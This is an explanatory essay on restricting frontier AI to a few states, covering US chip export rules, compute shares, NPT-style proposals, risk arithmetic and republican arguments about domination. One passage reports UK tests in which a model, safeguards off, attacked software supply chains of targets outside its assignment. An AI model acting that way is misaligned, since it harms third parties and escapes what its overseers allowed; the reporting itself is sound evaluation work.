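# Restricting frontier AI to a few states and the concentration of power it brings

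## What restricting frontier AI to a few states involves

Restricting frontier AI to a few states is a proposed way to lower the risk that AI causes a catastrophe, and it is already partly in use. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the ability to train them. Supporters of restriction want to prevent proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to more states, groups or individuals. Much like supporters of nuclear non-proliferation, they argue that if an AI system could help its user make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, fewer holders should mean fewer chances of misuse or accident. Critics worry about power concentration, in which fewer actors hold a growing share of the ability to decide outcomes for others.

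A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to limit the spread of a dangerous technology, but it also gives the United States power to choose who else may have it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control office, had for years restricted sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, and it wanted to stop those companies from renting the same chips in third countries. A supplier now needs a US licence to ship such chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a Chinese company. That amount equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where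 BIS sees a high risk of diversion. A Brazilian company that wants to build a large AI data centre at home therefore depends on US approval, while a US company building one in Brazil needs no licence if it meets reporting requirements.

A tiered regime lets some states develop or use frontier AI and denies this to others. The club is the group of states that the regime allows to develop frontier AI. The November rule is not a full tiered regime, because it controls chips but not who may train a model.

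### Building, holding and using a model

A state can train its own frontier model, hold a copy of a model someone else trained, or use a model that runs on another country's computers. Different controls work on each kind of access, and an excluded state loses something different in each case.

Training depends on compute, the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, 10,000 times as many as GPT-2, and that another 10,000-fold increase is possible by 2030. A training run of that size would need tens of millions of H100-class chips, about 5 gigawatts of electricity and a cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. A developer would have to buy chips in bulk to start such a project and could not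 easily hide it.

Very few companies supply those chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. TSMC relies on the Dutch company ASML for lithography machines, which print the circuits. Many steps in the supply chain have between one and three suppliers. By comparison, Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the goods monitored by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a cartel of nuclear exporters. The AI suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. They built their position over decades at a cost of trillions of dollars, which is why newcomers have struggled to join them. Stockpiling helps little, because each generation of chips becomes outdated within a few years. Controls on chip-making equipment therefore limit a country's ability to make chips, and controls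 on finished chips limit its ability to train models in the meantime.

Restricting who holds a trained model depends on the security of the developer's own systems. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds a copy can run it. They are a computer file, so a thief or a careless employee can transfer in an afternoon what took months and billions of dollars to produce. RAND, a US research institute, grades developers' security on a five-level scale. In September 2024 Belfield wrote that no company yet met the third level, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders but not the intelligence service of a leading state. Some developers deliberately publish their weights. Anyone may download these open-weight models, so nobody can later withdraw access to them. Chip controls can only slow the use of such models, since a large model needs good hardware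 to serve many users.

Most people and governments that use frontier AI instead send requests over the internet to a model on the developer's servers. The developer can monitor this use, limit it or end it the same day. In normal times, this is the mildest form of restriction for an excluded state, because its hospitals and companies can still use the technology, but it also leaves the state most dependent on its supplier. Segal warns in *The AI Balance of Power* that large technology firms could cut weaker states off from data, compute or models in a dispute over tax or content moderation.

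A cloud computing customer who rents enough chips in somebody else's data centre can train its own model without receiving any hardware or weights. BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity fell outside US export rules, because the seller shipped nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the November rule departs from that advice, and that BIS had earlier sought a new statute, apparently because it thought it lacked the authority to restrict remote access. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign data centre that later starts to serve a large Chinese customer needs US permission for chips it has already installed.

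### Who has the compute now

In October 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI used customs records and production data to produce the latest broad estimate of where AI chips have gone. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts the US share of the AI compute supplied since 2022 at 72% and the Chinese share at about 10%, including chips made in China. Epoch AI's earlier count of large chip clusters by location, from May 2025, gave the United States about 75% and China 15%. The lower Chinese figure in the newer estimate does not prove that China's position has worsened, because that estimate covers all chips delivered over several years, while the earlier count covers known clusters on one date.

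Even so, the gap appears to be widening. According to Epoch AI figures reported in Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter and so a weaker source, the United States received 60 to 63% of new AI compute in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China cannot yet make up the difference with domestic production. Epoch expects Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

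Germany, Japan and France used to rank high in supercomputing but now have marginal shares of AI clusters, although US controls were never aimed at them. Their shares are small because of investment decisions, most of them made by American companies. Five of these companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Formally restricting frontier AI to a few states would thus give legal force to a concentration that the market has largely produced already, and it would block latecomers who could still catch up by spending enough money.

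National shares also don't show how many chips were smuggled. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips into China up to the end of 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all Chinese AI compute. When Belfield wrote in 2024, most assessments held that diversion was small. If Epoch's estimate is even roughly right, export controls have made compute more expensive and scarcer for Chinese developers but have not prevented large-scale smuggling.

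### Existing controls and proposed agreements

The oldest part of the present system is the US chip controls on China, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced in October 2022 and tightened a year later. BIS said they were meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to manufacture advanced chips critical for military advantage. The controls depend on the cooperation of the other countries in the supply chain, because the United States does not make the chips or most of the chipmaking machines on its own.

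In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended licensing to the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers. Companies from the first tier, the United States and eighteen close allies, could buy advanced chips with few limits. The third tier consisted of China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo, which remained under a near-ban. Most other countries were in the second tier and could import chips up to a national cap, with extra room for buyers that passed a security review. Small orders, such as those of universities, needed no licence, according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said that the rule would keep the most advanced AI away from adversaries while the United States shared the benefits with partners, but Nvidia called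 it "unprecedented and misguided".

The rule also placed an export control on model weights, so it covered two of the three activities described above. No government has written anything closer to a tiered regime for AI, but the rule never operated. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and the formal repeal came only with the new chip rule of November 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The repeal removed both the country tiers and the control on weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Licences are still required for a list of destinations, which had about 40 countries before November and has gained five since.

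One government adopted the Diffusion Rule, and the countries in its second tier had no say in it. Several scholars have looked for a form of restriction that excluded states might accept, and most of them start with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). The NPT, which opened for signature in 1968, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Each had tested a nuclear device before 1967, which is the only criterion for that status. All other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In exchange, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate towards disarmament, though nobody has been able to enforce that promise. Article III helps enforce the bargain by forbidding parties to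 export nuclear material or processing equipment to non-nuclear states outside IAEA safeguards.

Belfield proposes applying this last mechanism to AI chips. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, participating states would refuse to export large quantities of advanced chips to any state that did not comply with the safeguards of a new International AI Agency. He describes a gradual path, in which chip makers and sellers would first enter every advanced chip in a registry under a unique identifier. Auditors would then check at random that chips were where the registry listed them, and the last recorded owner would be responsible for any missing chips. Later chips would carry hardware that either helps confirm their location, by measuring how long they take to respond to a coded signal, or shuts them down unless a counterparty keeps renewing its permission. Members would withhold chips from states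 outside the agency only as the last step.

On paper this is more open than the NPT, because a state gains entry by its conduct and can regain it after a lapse, but much depends on who writes the safeguards. Belfield thinks an agency of US allies without China is the more likely outcome. His most ambitious proposal, for the United States and its allies to carry out frontier training runs jointly, comes close to a club in the full sense. He concedes that critics may attack the agreement, as they have attacked the NPT, for unfairly dividing states that may hold a dangerous capability from those that may not. He replies that chip controls already exist and will continue, and that an agreement would at least offer a way out of them. This is somewhat persuasive for China, which faces the controls in any case, but less so for importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which would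 have to meet conditions they did not help draft.

A related proposal, Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", tries to reduce the divide by requiring members to share the benefits of frontier AI widely. Members would also regulate frontier AI at home and jointly deny essential inputs to states that stay outside. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, discusses the proposal among 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history, and reports the criticism that plans built on a club of advanced states risk deepening global inequality.

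Critics in Hatz's review dispute how well the nuclear model fits AI, because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, private firms lead its development, and software is hard to detect. Controls on physical inputs carry over fairly well, since chips are at least as scarce as enrichment equipment, but controls on finished products carry over badly. A state that steals a bomb design still has to obtain uranium, whereas a state that steals a model's weights has the model and needs only chips to run it.

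Hatz summarises work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who contrast the NPT with the Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal to place nuclear technology under international control. The Soviet Union rejected that plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The NPT became possible only after both superpowers could destroy each other and each saw a benefit in stopping other states from getting nuclear weapons. By this account, a treaty on frontier AI would have to wait until the United States and China saw their own rivalry in a similar way.

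### The position at the end of 2026

After a summit between President Trump and President Xi in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting serious incidents, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general, while researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that surpasses humans in every field. In mid-November the incident channel was still not working, according to VOA (2026), the US government's international broadcaster. The two leaders met again that month in Shenzhen, and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks contains that agreement.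 The talks do not cover which other states may develop frontier AI, and in Shenzhen Trump spoke against "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

The United States has meanwhile organised its partners around the supply chain. On 15 November it signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. All ten belong to Pax Silica, a US-led technology supply chain initiative begun in December 2025. Jacob Helberg, the US official who runs it, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign a week later, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). The signatories promise to protect sensitive technologies from theft and illicit transfer, guard the ports, networks and energy systems that AI depends on, and set up working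 groups. The full text, in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), contains no limit on who may train a frontier model and no promise that members will receive chips.

China objects to it nonetheless. Asked about the Declaration, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that the technology should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings. The State Department had said at the launch of Pax Silica that it did not aim to isolate any one country. But the chip rule that BIS released within a day of the signing also restricts three of the nine partners. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates now need US licences for advanced chips, with exceptions for certain buyers. Chip designers headquartered in Israel cannot obtain the "authorized" status available to their competitors in Taiwan, and Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for those that BIS has not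 separately approved. China, the main target of the controls, can still buy some of Nvidia's H200 chips under licence.

The United States decides by licence which countries, and sometimes which companies, may obtain the chips needed for frontier AI. It can change those decisions without the consent of the countries they affect, including its own partners. No treaty yet restricts frontier AI to a group of states.

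## The case for restriction: how risk grows with the number of developers

US chip licensing slows the spread of frontier AI without settling who may develop it. People who want a stricter regime usually rely on some version of this argument:

1. Frontier AI can help its holder cause mass harm.
2. Defences will not keep pace with the new means of attack.
3. Each additional holder adds to the risk.
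4. Once a dangerous model has spread, nobody can take it back.
5. Restriction can hold for long enough to matter.

Therefore, states should restrict frontier AI early, before many actors have it.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. If defences did keep pace, for example, wide access would do little damage, and a restriction that lasted only a few weeks would not be worth its drawbacks.

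### The evidence that frontier AI is dangerous

Most of the concern is about biological weapons and cyberattacks, because a small group with enough expertise could do great damage with either. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) note in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the cult had limited expertise, and argue that a similar group with an AI adviser could design a lethal pathogen, find the materials and plan its release. They add that some AI systems without safeguards already outperform experts on many virology tests.

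AI can also find dangerous chemicals. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) describe how researchers at a small US drug company used AI to search for toxic molecules and found 40,000 candidates within hours. Some were known poisons such as the nerve agent VX, and the software predicted that many others would be far more toxic. To use one of these molecules as a weapon, somebody would still have to make it, store it and spread it.

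In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published the only randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with practical laboratory work. Novices with access to AI models did not do significantly better on the primary measure than those without. The models dated from mid-2025, however, and nobody appears to have run a similar trial with the models of 2026. The result is therefore evidence against the claim that AI had already turned novices into capable bioweapon makers by 2025, but it is much weaker evidence about current systems.

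The evidence on cyberattacks is stronger. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported on its tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed an attack on the software supply chain of targets outside its assignment. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs. Because the safeguards were off, these figures are a better guide to what a thief could do with the weights than to what an ordinary customer could.

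Nobody had asked the model to carry out this attack, so the test also suggests misalignment, which is when an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. If misalignment can cause a catastrophe, even a state with good intentions may be dangerous if it has frontier AI.

### Whether defences can keep pace

A technology is offence-dominant when it makes attacking cheaper or easier than defending. Hendrycks and colleagues think states should let defence-dominant technologies spread widely but restrict offence-dominant ones that could cause a catastrophe. They place AI in the restricted group because of its uses in biology and against critical infrastructure. An engineered virus copies itself while scientists are still looking for a treatment, and many natural viruses still have no cure. Defenders of infrastructure have to deal with every known flaw in their software, because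 an attacker needs only one. Power and water systems often run with such flaws for years because operators cannot interrupt the service or the company that wrote the software has gone out of business.

They accept that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is more resilient, so the premise concerns particular weak points, not computer security in general. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) are also pessimistic about investing in defence instead of restriction, because they think biological weapons are much easier to build than to defend against.

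Both works rely on examples and do not measure the balance. Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to stockpile protective equipment and strengthen infrastructure, which would make little sense if defence were hopeless. A more plausible version of the premise is that defences will arrive late. A temporary restriction could then be very useful, provided governments build the defences while it lasts.

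### How risk adds up across developers

Suppose that n developers each have a probability p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and that one developer's fate has no bearing on another's. Each avoids catastrophe with probability 1 − p, so all of them avoid it with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The probability of at least one catastrophe is then:

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If each developer independently has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is 4.9% with five developers and 63.4% with 100. The 1% is only an illustration, as nobody has a reliable estimate of the true figure.

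The risk also accumulates over time. If each developer had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, five developers would reach a 63.4% chance of at least one catastrophe after twenty years, the same level that 100 developers would reach in one year. Limiting the number of developers therefore delays a catastrophe more than it prevents one, unless those developers use the time to reduce the risk that each of them poses.

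Real developers differ, and their risks often have common causes. The results below come from the same kind of calculation under different assumptions.

| Developers | Assumption about yearly risk | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% each, independent | 4.9% |
| 100 | 1% each, independent | 63.4% |
| 5 | Four at 0.1% and one at 10%, independent | 10.4% |
| 100 | Even odds that everyone's risk is 2% or that it is zero | 43.4% |
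| 100 | 1%, and all fail together or not at all | 1% |
| 5 | 10% each because they are racing, independent | 41.0% |

When some developers are more careful than others, the formula multiplies together each one's chance of avoiding catastrophe. With four careful developers and one reckless one, removing the reckless one would cut the total risk from 10.4% to 0.4%. This is a good argument for keeping frontier AI away from terrorists, but a weaker one for excluding a careful state. Still, every extra developer is another place from which somebody could steal a model.

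The number of developers matters less when their failures share a cause. If all of them relied on the same safety technique and it had a hidden flaw, they might all fail together, and at least one catastrophe would be hardly more likely with a hundred developers than with five. Uncertainty about whether frontier AI is dangerous at all has a similar but weaker effect. If there are even odds that every developer's risk is 2% or zero, the average risk is still 1%, but the chance of at least one catastrophe among 100 developers is 20 percentage points lower than if each had a known, independent risk of 1%. However, a shared flaw could cause harm in many places at once, which makes the lower probability less reassuring.

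The formula also treats p as fixed, but competition may raise it. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race would accept a double-digit chance of losing control of an AI system rather than fall behind a rival. Five racing states at 10% each would create a total risk of 41%, slightly more than fifty developers at 1% each. Excluded states may also become more reckless. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that a state with little computing power and serious security problems is less likely to accept the burden of developing advanced systems safely. Reducing such a state's access to computing power without ending it could therefore do more harm than good.

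### Mistakes by well-meaning developers

Even if every developer means well, a harmful decision becomes more likely as the number of developers grows. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of agents who all want to serve the common good and can each take an action that affects everybody. If each follows its own judgement, somebody will take the action more often than is best for the group, because one agent who overrates the benefits is enough. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

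Suppose publishing a model would do harm, with a true value of −1 on some scale. Each developer estimates that value independently, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1, and publishes if its estimate is above zero. A single developer would publish by mistake 15.9% of the time. The chance that at least one developer publishes rises to 57.8% with five developers and 82.2% with ten.

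On these numbers, a club of five would still publish the harmful model more often than not. Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which discourages anyone from acting alone, rather than a smaller group. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, lists several ways to avoid the curse: a joint decision procedure, deliberation before acting and a norm of deferring to the other members. Developers could adopt any of these without excluding anyone, though a hundred developers would find this much harder than five would.

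The principle also restrains people who are right when the majority is wrong. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues themselves concede that the historical record does not clearly support the principle. For AI, it is most convincing when an action cannot be reversed, such as publishing a model's weights. A developer that wrongly withholds its weights can still publish them later.

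### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has also considered a technology so destructive and easy to use that almost anyone could cause a disaster. In his thought experiment, which the economist Robin Hanson quotes in the blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, physicists discover that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery are enough to make a nuclear bomb. Governments might then ban all research in nuclear physics, or try to eliminate glass, metal or every source of electric current. If they failed, societies might break up into factions that fought nuclear civil wars until nobody could make another bomb.

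Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, in which a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that at some level of technology civilisation will almost certainly be destroyed this way unless it greatly improves its limited capacity for preventive policing and global governance. He does not claim to have proved this, but he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The Next Web (2019) lists the four responses he considers: restricting technological development, preventing there from being a large population of actors with a wide range of motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance.

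In *The vulnerable world hypothesis*, Bostrom lists four possible ways to protect civilization from dangerous technologies. Restricting frontier AI to a few states would partly achieve the first two, which are to limit technological development and to avoid having a large population of actors with widely varying motives. Bostrom argues that general protection would require the other two. Governments would have to be able to stop individuals and small groups from doing things that are already highly illegal, and the world would have to solve its gravest coordination problems reliably, even when states' vital interests push them to defect. Restricting frontier AI to a few states would not put every individual under surveillance, and it might not bind the states that keep access.

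Bostrom admits that his argument gives a reason to strengthen surveillance and preventive policing, though other considerations could outweigh it. If frontier AI is as dangerous as supporters of a limited regime fear, controls on chips and companies may be too weak. Stronger protection would require powers that many of these supporters would not want any government to have.

### Why early controls are less intrusive

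In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model. Within about a week somebody had posted them online for anyone to download, and Meta had no way to recall the copies.

Even perfect security for weights would not stop others from training an equivalent model later, when it costs less. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a finding from computer vision that, every six months, better algorithms halve the computing power needed to train a given model. If that rate applied to a dangerous model that needs 10,000 chips today, it would need about ten in five years, even if chips did not improve. Language models may improve at a different rate, but even a tenth of that rate would matter over a few decades.

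As the cost of training a dangerous model falls, enforcement has to reach more people. While training one requires a large data centre, governments can watch bulk chip sales, satellite images and a few dozen companies. Once ten chips are enough, inspectors would have to enter ordinary offices and universities, and might eventually have to monitor what people do on their own computers. These measures would also be less likely to work, because a developer can conceal a training run by spreading it over several sites or running it more slowly. Similarly, the US government could control strong encryption fairly well while it needed expensive machines, but not once personal computers could run it.

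Rules that cover only frontier models would miss part of this problem. A model that can help make a biological weapon is still dangerous after better models overtake it. Regulators would have to keep lowering the amount of computing power that triggers controls, even as the frontier advanced.

This is a good reason to start early, but Emery-Xu and colleagues refer to the Collingridge dilemma: governments that regulate a technology too soon may aim at the wrong risks, while governments that wait find it in the hands of actors who are harder to regulate. They also see a political reason to act early, because states that do not yet know who will win an AI race are more willing to limit it, whereas a state that expects to win may prefer rules that only keep others out.

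### Controls on chips, weights and use

Hendrycks and colleagues propose controls on all three, alongside a system in which superpowers threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects to deter attempts at dominance. The controls would target "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Most states that a club would exclude, such as Brazil or Indonesia, are neither.

They aim to treat chips like enriched uranium. A seller would apply for a licence that identified the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Companies with a good record could skip the application if they reported every resale or relocation. Officials would visit data centres, install cameras that reveal tampering, and verify that old chips had been disposed of, so that nobody could secretly resell them. New firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, could add location checks and expiring permissions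 much like those in Belfield's proposal. The checks would locate a chip to within tens to hundreds of kilometres, usually enough to identify the country. A chip could also be blocked from connecting to unapproved chips. They expect these measures to reduce smuggling but not end it.

They want security for weights and research ideas that can withstand well-resourced terrorists and disloyal employees. They do not try to keep out a rival superpower, because this could take years and would drive away foreign researchers. Chinese nationals, they say, make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most US AI companies. They worry less about theft by China than about published models, which terrorists can download, and they propose an international ban on releasing the weights of models with the skills of an expert virologist. If they are right about security, the United States could not keep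 its most advanced models to itself for long, and a realistic group of states with frontier AI would have to include China.

Customers who use a model over the internet would face a different set of safeguards. Developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests. They would also filter questions and answers, and check the identity of customers, such as virologists, who need sensitive capabilities. Some systems have resisted tens of thousands of attempts to get around such safeguards before one succeeded. Governments would test the safeguards, and developers would be partly liable by default if somebody used their systems to cause major harm. These measures could protect against misuse while people in excluded states continued to use frontier AI, but they work only while the weights stay with the developer.

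Hendrycks and colleagues see these measures as a way to give governments time to strengthen infrastructure and prepare for attacks, not as a permanent solution to misuse.

### How much time a restriction could buy

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the leading models by about four months. If that gap holds, anyone could download a model with a dangerous capability about four months after the capability first appears in a closed model. That is very little time to develop and distribute a treatment for a new virus, and much less than many utilities would need to replace old software.

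A stricter regime could probably delay other actors for longer, because developers can now legally publish their weights. If the leading AI states banned the publication of dangerous models, other actors would have to train or steal one, and the delay would depend on their access to chips and on the developers' security. The ban would need China's support, since Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models. An alliance limited to the United States and its partners could therefore restrict its own companies without lengthening the delay by much.

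The estimate is also general, and the gap in a particular field such as virology may be longer or shorter. Supporters of restriction need to show that the gap would last longer than it takes to build a specific defence. Four months might be enough to fix a flaw in a web browser, for instance, but not to prepare a country for an engineered pandemic.

### A club compared with other regimes

Emery-Xu and colleagues identify four international regimes that might control the military use of advanced AI. One, which they call "NPT+", is a club modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would limit development to a few states, set norms for how those states use the technology, and compensate the rest with economic benefits, perhaps including online access to AI systems. The other three are verified limits on development in every state, a single international organisation with a monopoly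 on the most advanced AI, and the dominance of one actor too far ahead for others to catch up.

The club's main advantage is that it requires less of powerful states. Tracking goods that cross borders is less intrusive than inspecting what happens inside a country, and members can detect violations more easily when there are only a few possible culprits. The club also protects its members' lead, which gives them a reason to support it. By contrast, Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case of major powers agreeing to restrict the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute. The Biological Weapons Convention is not a clear exception, because the major powers already had nuclear weapons when they signed it. It also had no verification system, and the Soviet Union flagrantly violated it.

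Non-proliferation regimes also tend to weaken over time. Excluded states resent the economic cost, and companies in member states want to sell to them. After the Cold War, Western governments replaced their strict controls on exports to the Soviet bloc with the looser Wassenaar Arrangement. Powerful states are tempted to ignore violations by their friends, and anything other than chips is hard to monitor. Emery-Xu and colleagues think restricting chips will be difficult or impossible if ordinary businesses come to need the same ones as advanced AI developers.

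Whether a club would make the world safe depends on how risk changes as the technology improves. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after a nuclear attack, an additional warhead brought little benefit, and they were able to agree on limits. AI might follow the same course if developers learn to build safe systems that are nearly as capable as dangerous ones. Developers would then have less reason to take risks, and Emery-Xu and colleagues believe that keeping others out could be enough. But if a more powerful system is always worth some extra risk, the members themselves will eventually cause a catastrophe. For example, if five developers each have a 1% chance of causing one each year, the chance of at least one catastrophe reaches 63.4% after two decades. To prevent this, the world would need limits that also bind the members, or a monopoly, which a state could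 capture and use against everyone else.

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that it is too soon to say which of the proposed regimes is most feasible. But they think entrusting advanced AI to only some nations would probably make a stratified international system unavoidable, even if the excluded states received economic benefits.

Barnett and Scher are more pessimistic about the narrowest form of restriction, a US government project that seeks control over AI development worldwide. They rate the risk of misuse as low under such a project and high if governments continue to regulate lightly. But they rate the project's risks of war, loss of control of AI and harmful lock-in as high. Lock-in means that a distribution of power or set of rules can no longer be changed. They rate an internationally coordinated halt to frontier development as the safest option, with a medium risk of lock-in and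 low risks of misuse, war and loss of control. The ratings are their own judgements, and their institute favours a halt.

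## Power without accountability

Suppose that a club of AI states prevented every catastrophe its founders feared and never mistreated anyone. The excluded states might be safe and even prosperous, but they could use frontier AI only for as long as other governments allowed it. Republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy, treats this kind of dependence as a loss of freedom in itself. (The name refers to the Roman republic and has nothing to do with the US party.)

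### What domination means

The philosopher Philip Pettit gave the tradition its best-known modern form in *Republicanism* (1997). He defines domination as being subject to another's power to interfere at will, even if the other never uses that power. A master, employer or government has such power when nothing forces them to consider the interests and opinions of the people they affect. In later work Pettit put more weight on control, arguing that power does not dominate people who share equally in controlling how it is used.

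Pettit often returns to the case of a slave with a kind master. Nobody interferes with the slave, who lives as he pleases and may eat better than many free people. Pettit considers him unfree because he does as he likes only with the master's permission, even though it is hard to say that the arrangement harms him. The slave has reason to watch the master's mood, flatter him and drop any plan that might annoy him.

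Philosophers who define freedom as the absence of interference seem forced to call this slave free. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend such a definition, reply that the master's power reduces the slave's freedom only by making interference more likely. By this reasoning, a frontier AI club that could be trusted to leave others alone would take little freedom from them. Pettit's view implies that the club's good character would not be enough to keep them free.

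Interference can also occur without domination. A government interferes with people when it taxes them, but it does not dominate them if they help choose the legislature and can challenge the tax in court. Inequality is different from both, since one country can be much richer than its neighbour without having any power over it.

Pettit would probably count a club's refusal to supply AI as interference, although the club might object that a shop does not interfere with a customer by closing early. In his example, a pharmacist refuses, without good reason, to sell a medicine that somebody urgently needs. He counts this as interference because the customer depends on the pharmacist. A tiered regime would also go further than refusing to sell, because it would prevent third parties from selling, as US rules already do with chips made in Taiwan.

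### From persons to peoples

Pettit later applied the idea to international relations, first in "A Republican Law of Peoples" (2010). In *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, he argues for a world in which no state, international agency or multinational corporation dominates any people. An excluded state could depend on all three if it needed a US licence for its chips, a certificate from an inspection agency and an account with the company that runs the model.

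Pettit reserves this protection for states that represent their people, so India could object to its exclusion from a club but a dictatorship could not. Gädeke (2016) disagrees in *The Domination of States*, arguing that whoever dominates a state also dominates its people, at least in their basic power to decide how to constitute themselves politically. She also denies that greater freedom for individuals could justify dominating their state. On her view, a club could not dismiss the people of an autocracy because of their government, though her argument does not require anyone to give a dictator frontier AI.

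Other critics object that Pettit looks for an identifiable agent who imposes domination on purpose or through negligence. Much of today's dependence on American AI came from thousands of separate investment decisions, and nobody planned it. This objection would matter less for a formal club, because its members would decide whom to exclude.

### The argument and what accountability would require

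Applied to frontier AI, the argument has three premises:

1. The club controls something that other states cannot do without.
2. Those states cannot contest the club's decisions.
3. They have no exit, meaning no other source they could turn to at a bearable cost.

Therefore, the club dominates them, however well it behaves.

Domination comes in degrees because dependence, contestation and exit do. A state that could replace the club's models within a year would be less dominated than one that would need twenty years.

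A state can contest the club's decisions effectively only if the club is accountable to it. In a widely used definition from 2007, the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Lobbying creates no such relationship, because officials are free to ignore it.

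It also matters who the actor is accountable to. A US official may have to answer to Congress, the courts and eventually the voters, but not to a Brazilian hospital that loses access to frontier AI because of the official's decision.

### The order of 12 June 2026

The United States showed in June 2026 how quickly a government can use this power. On 9 June, the US AI company Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

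Three days later, at 5:21 pm on a Friday in Washington, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before providing either model to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that this included the company's own foreign employees. The restriction covered citizens of allied and adversary countries alike, but exempted foreigners with lawful US residence. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply. Because the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone.

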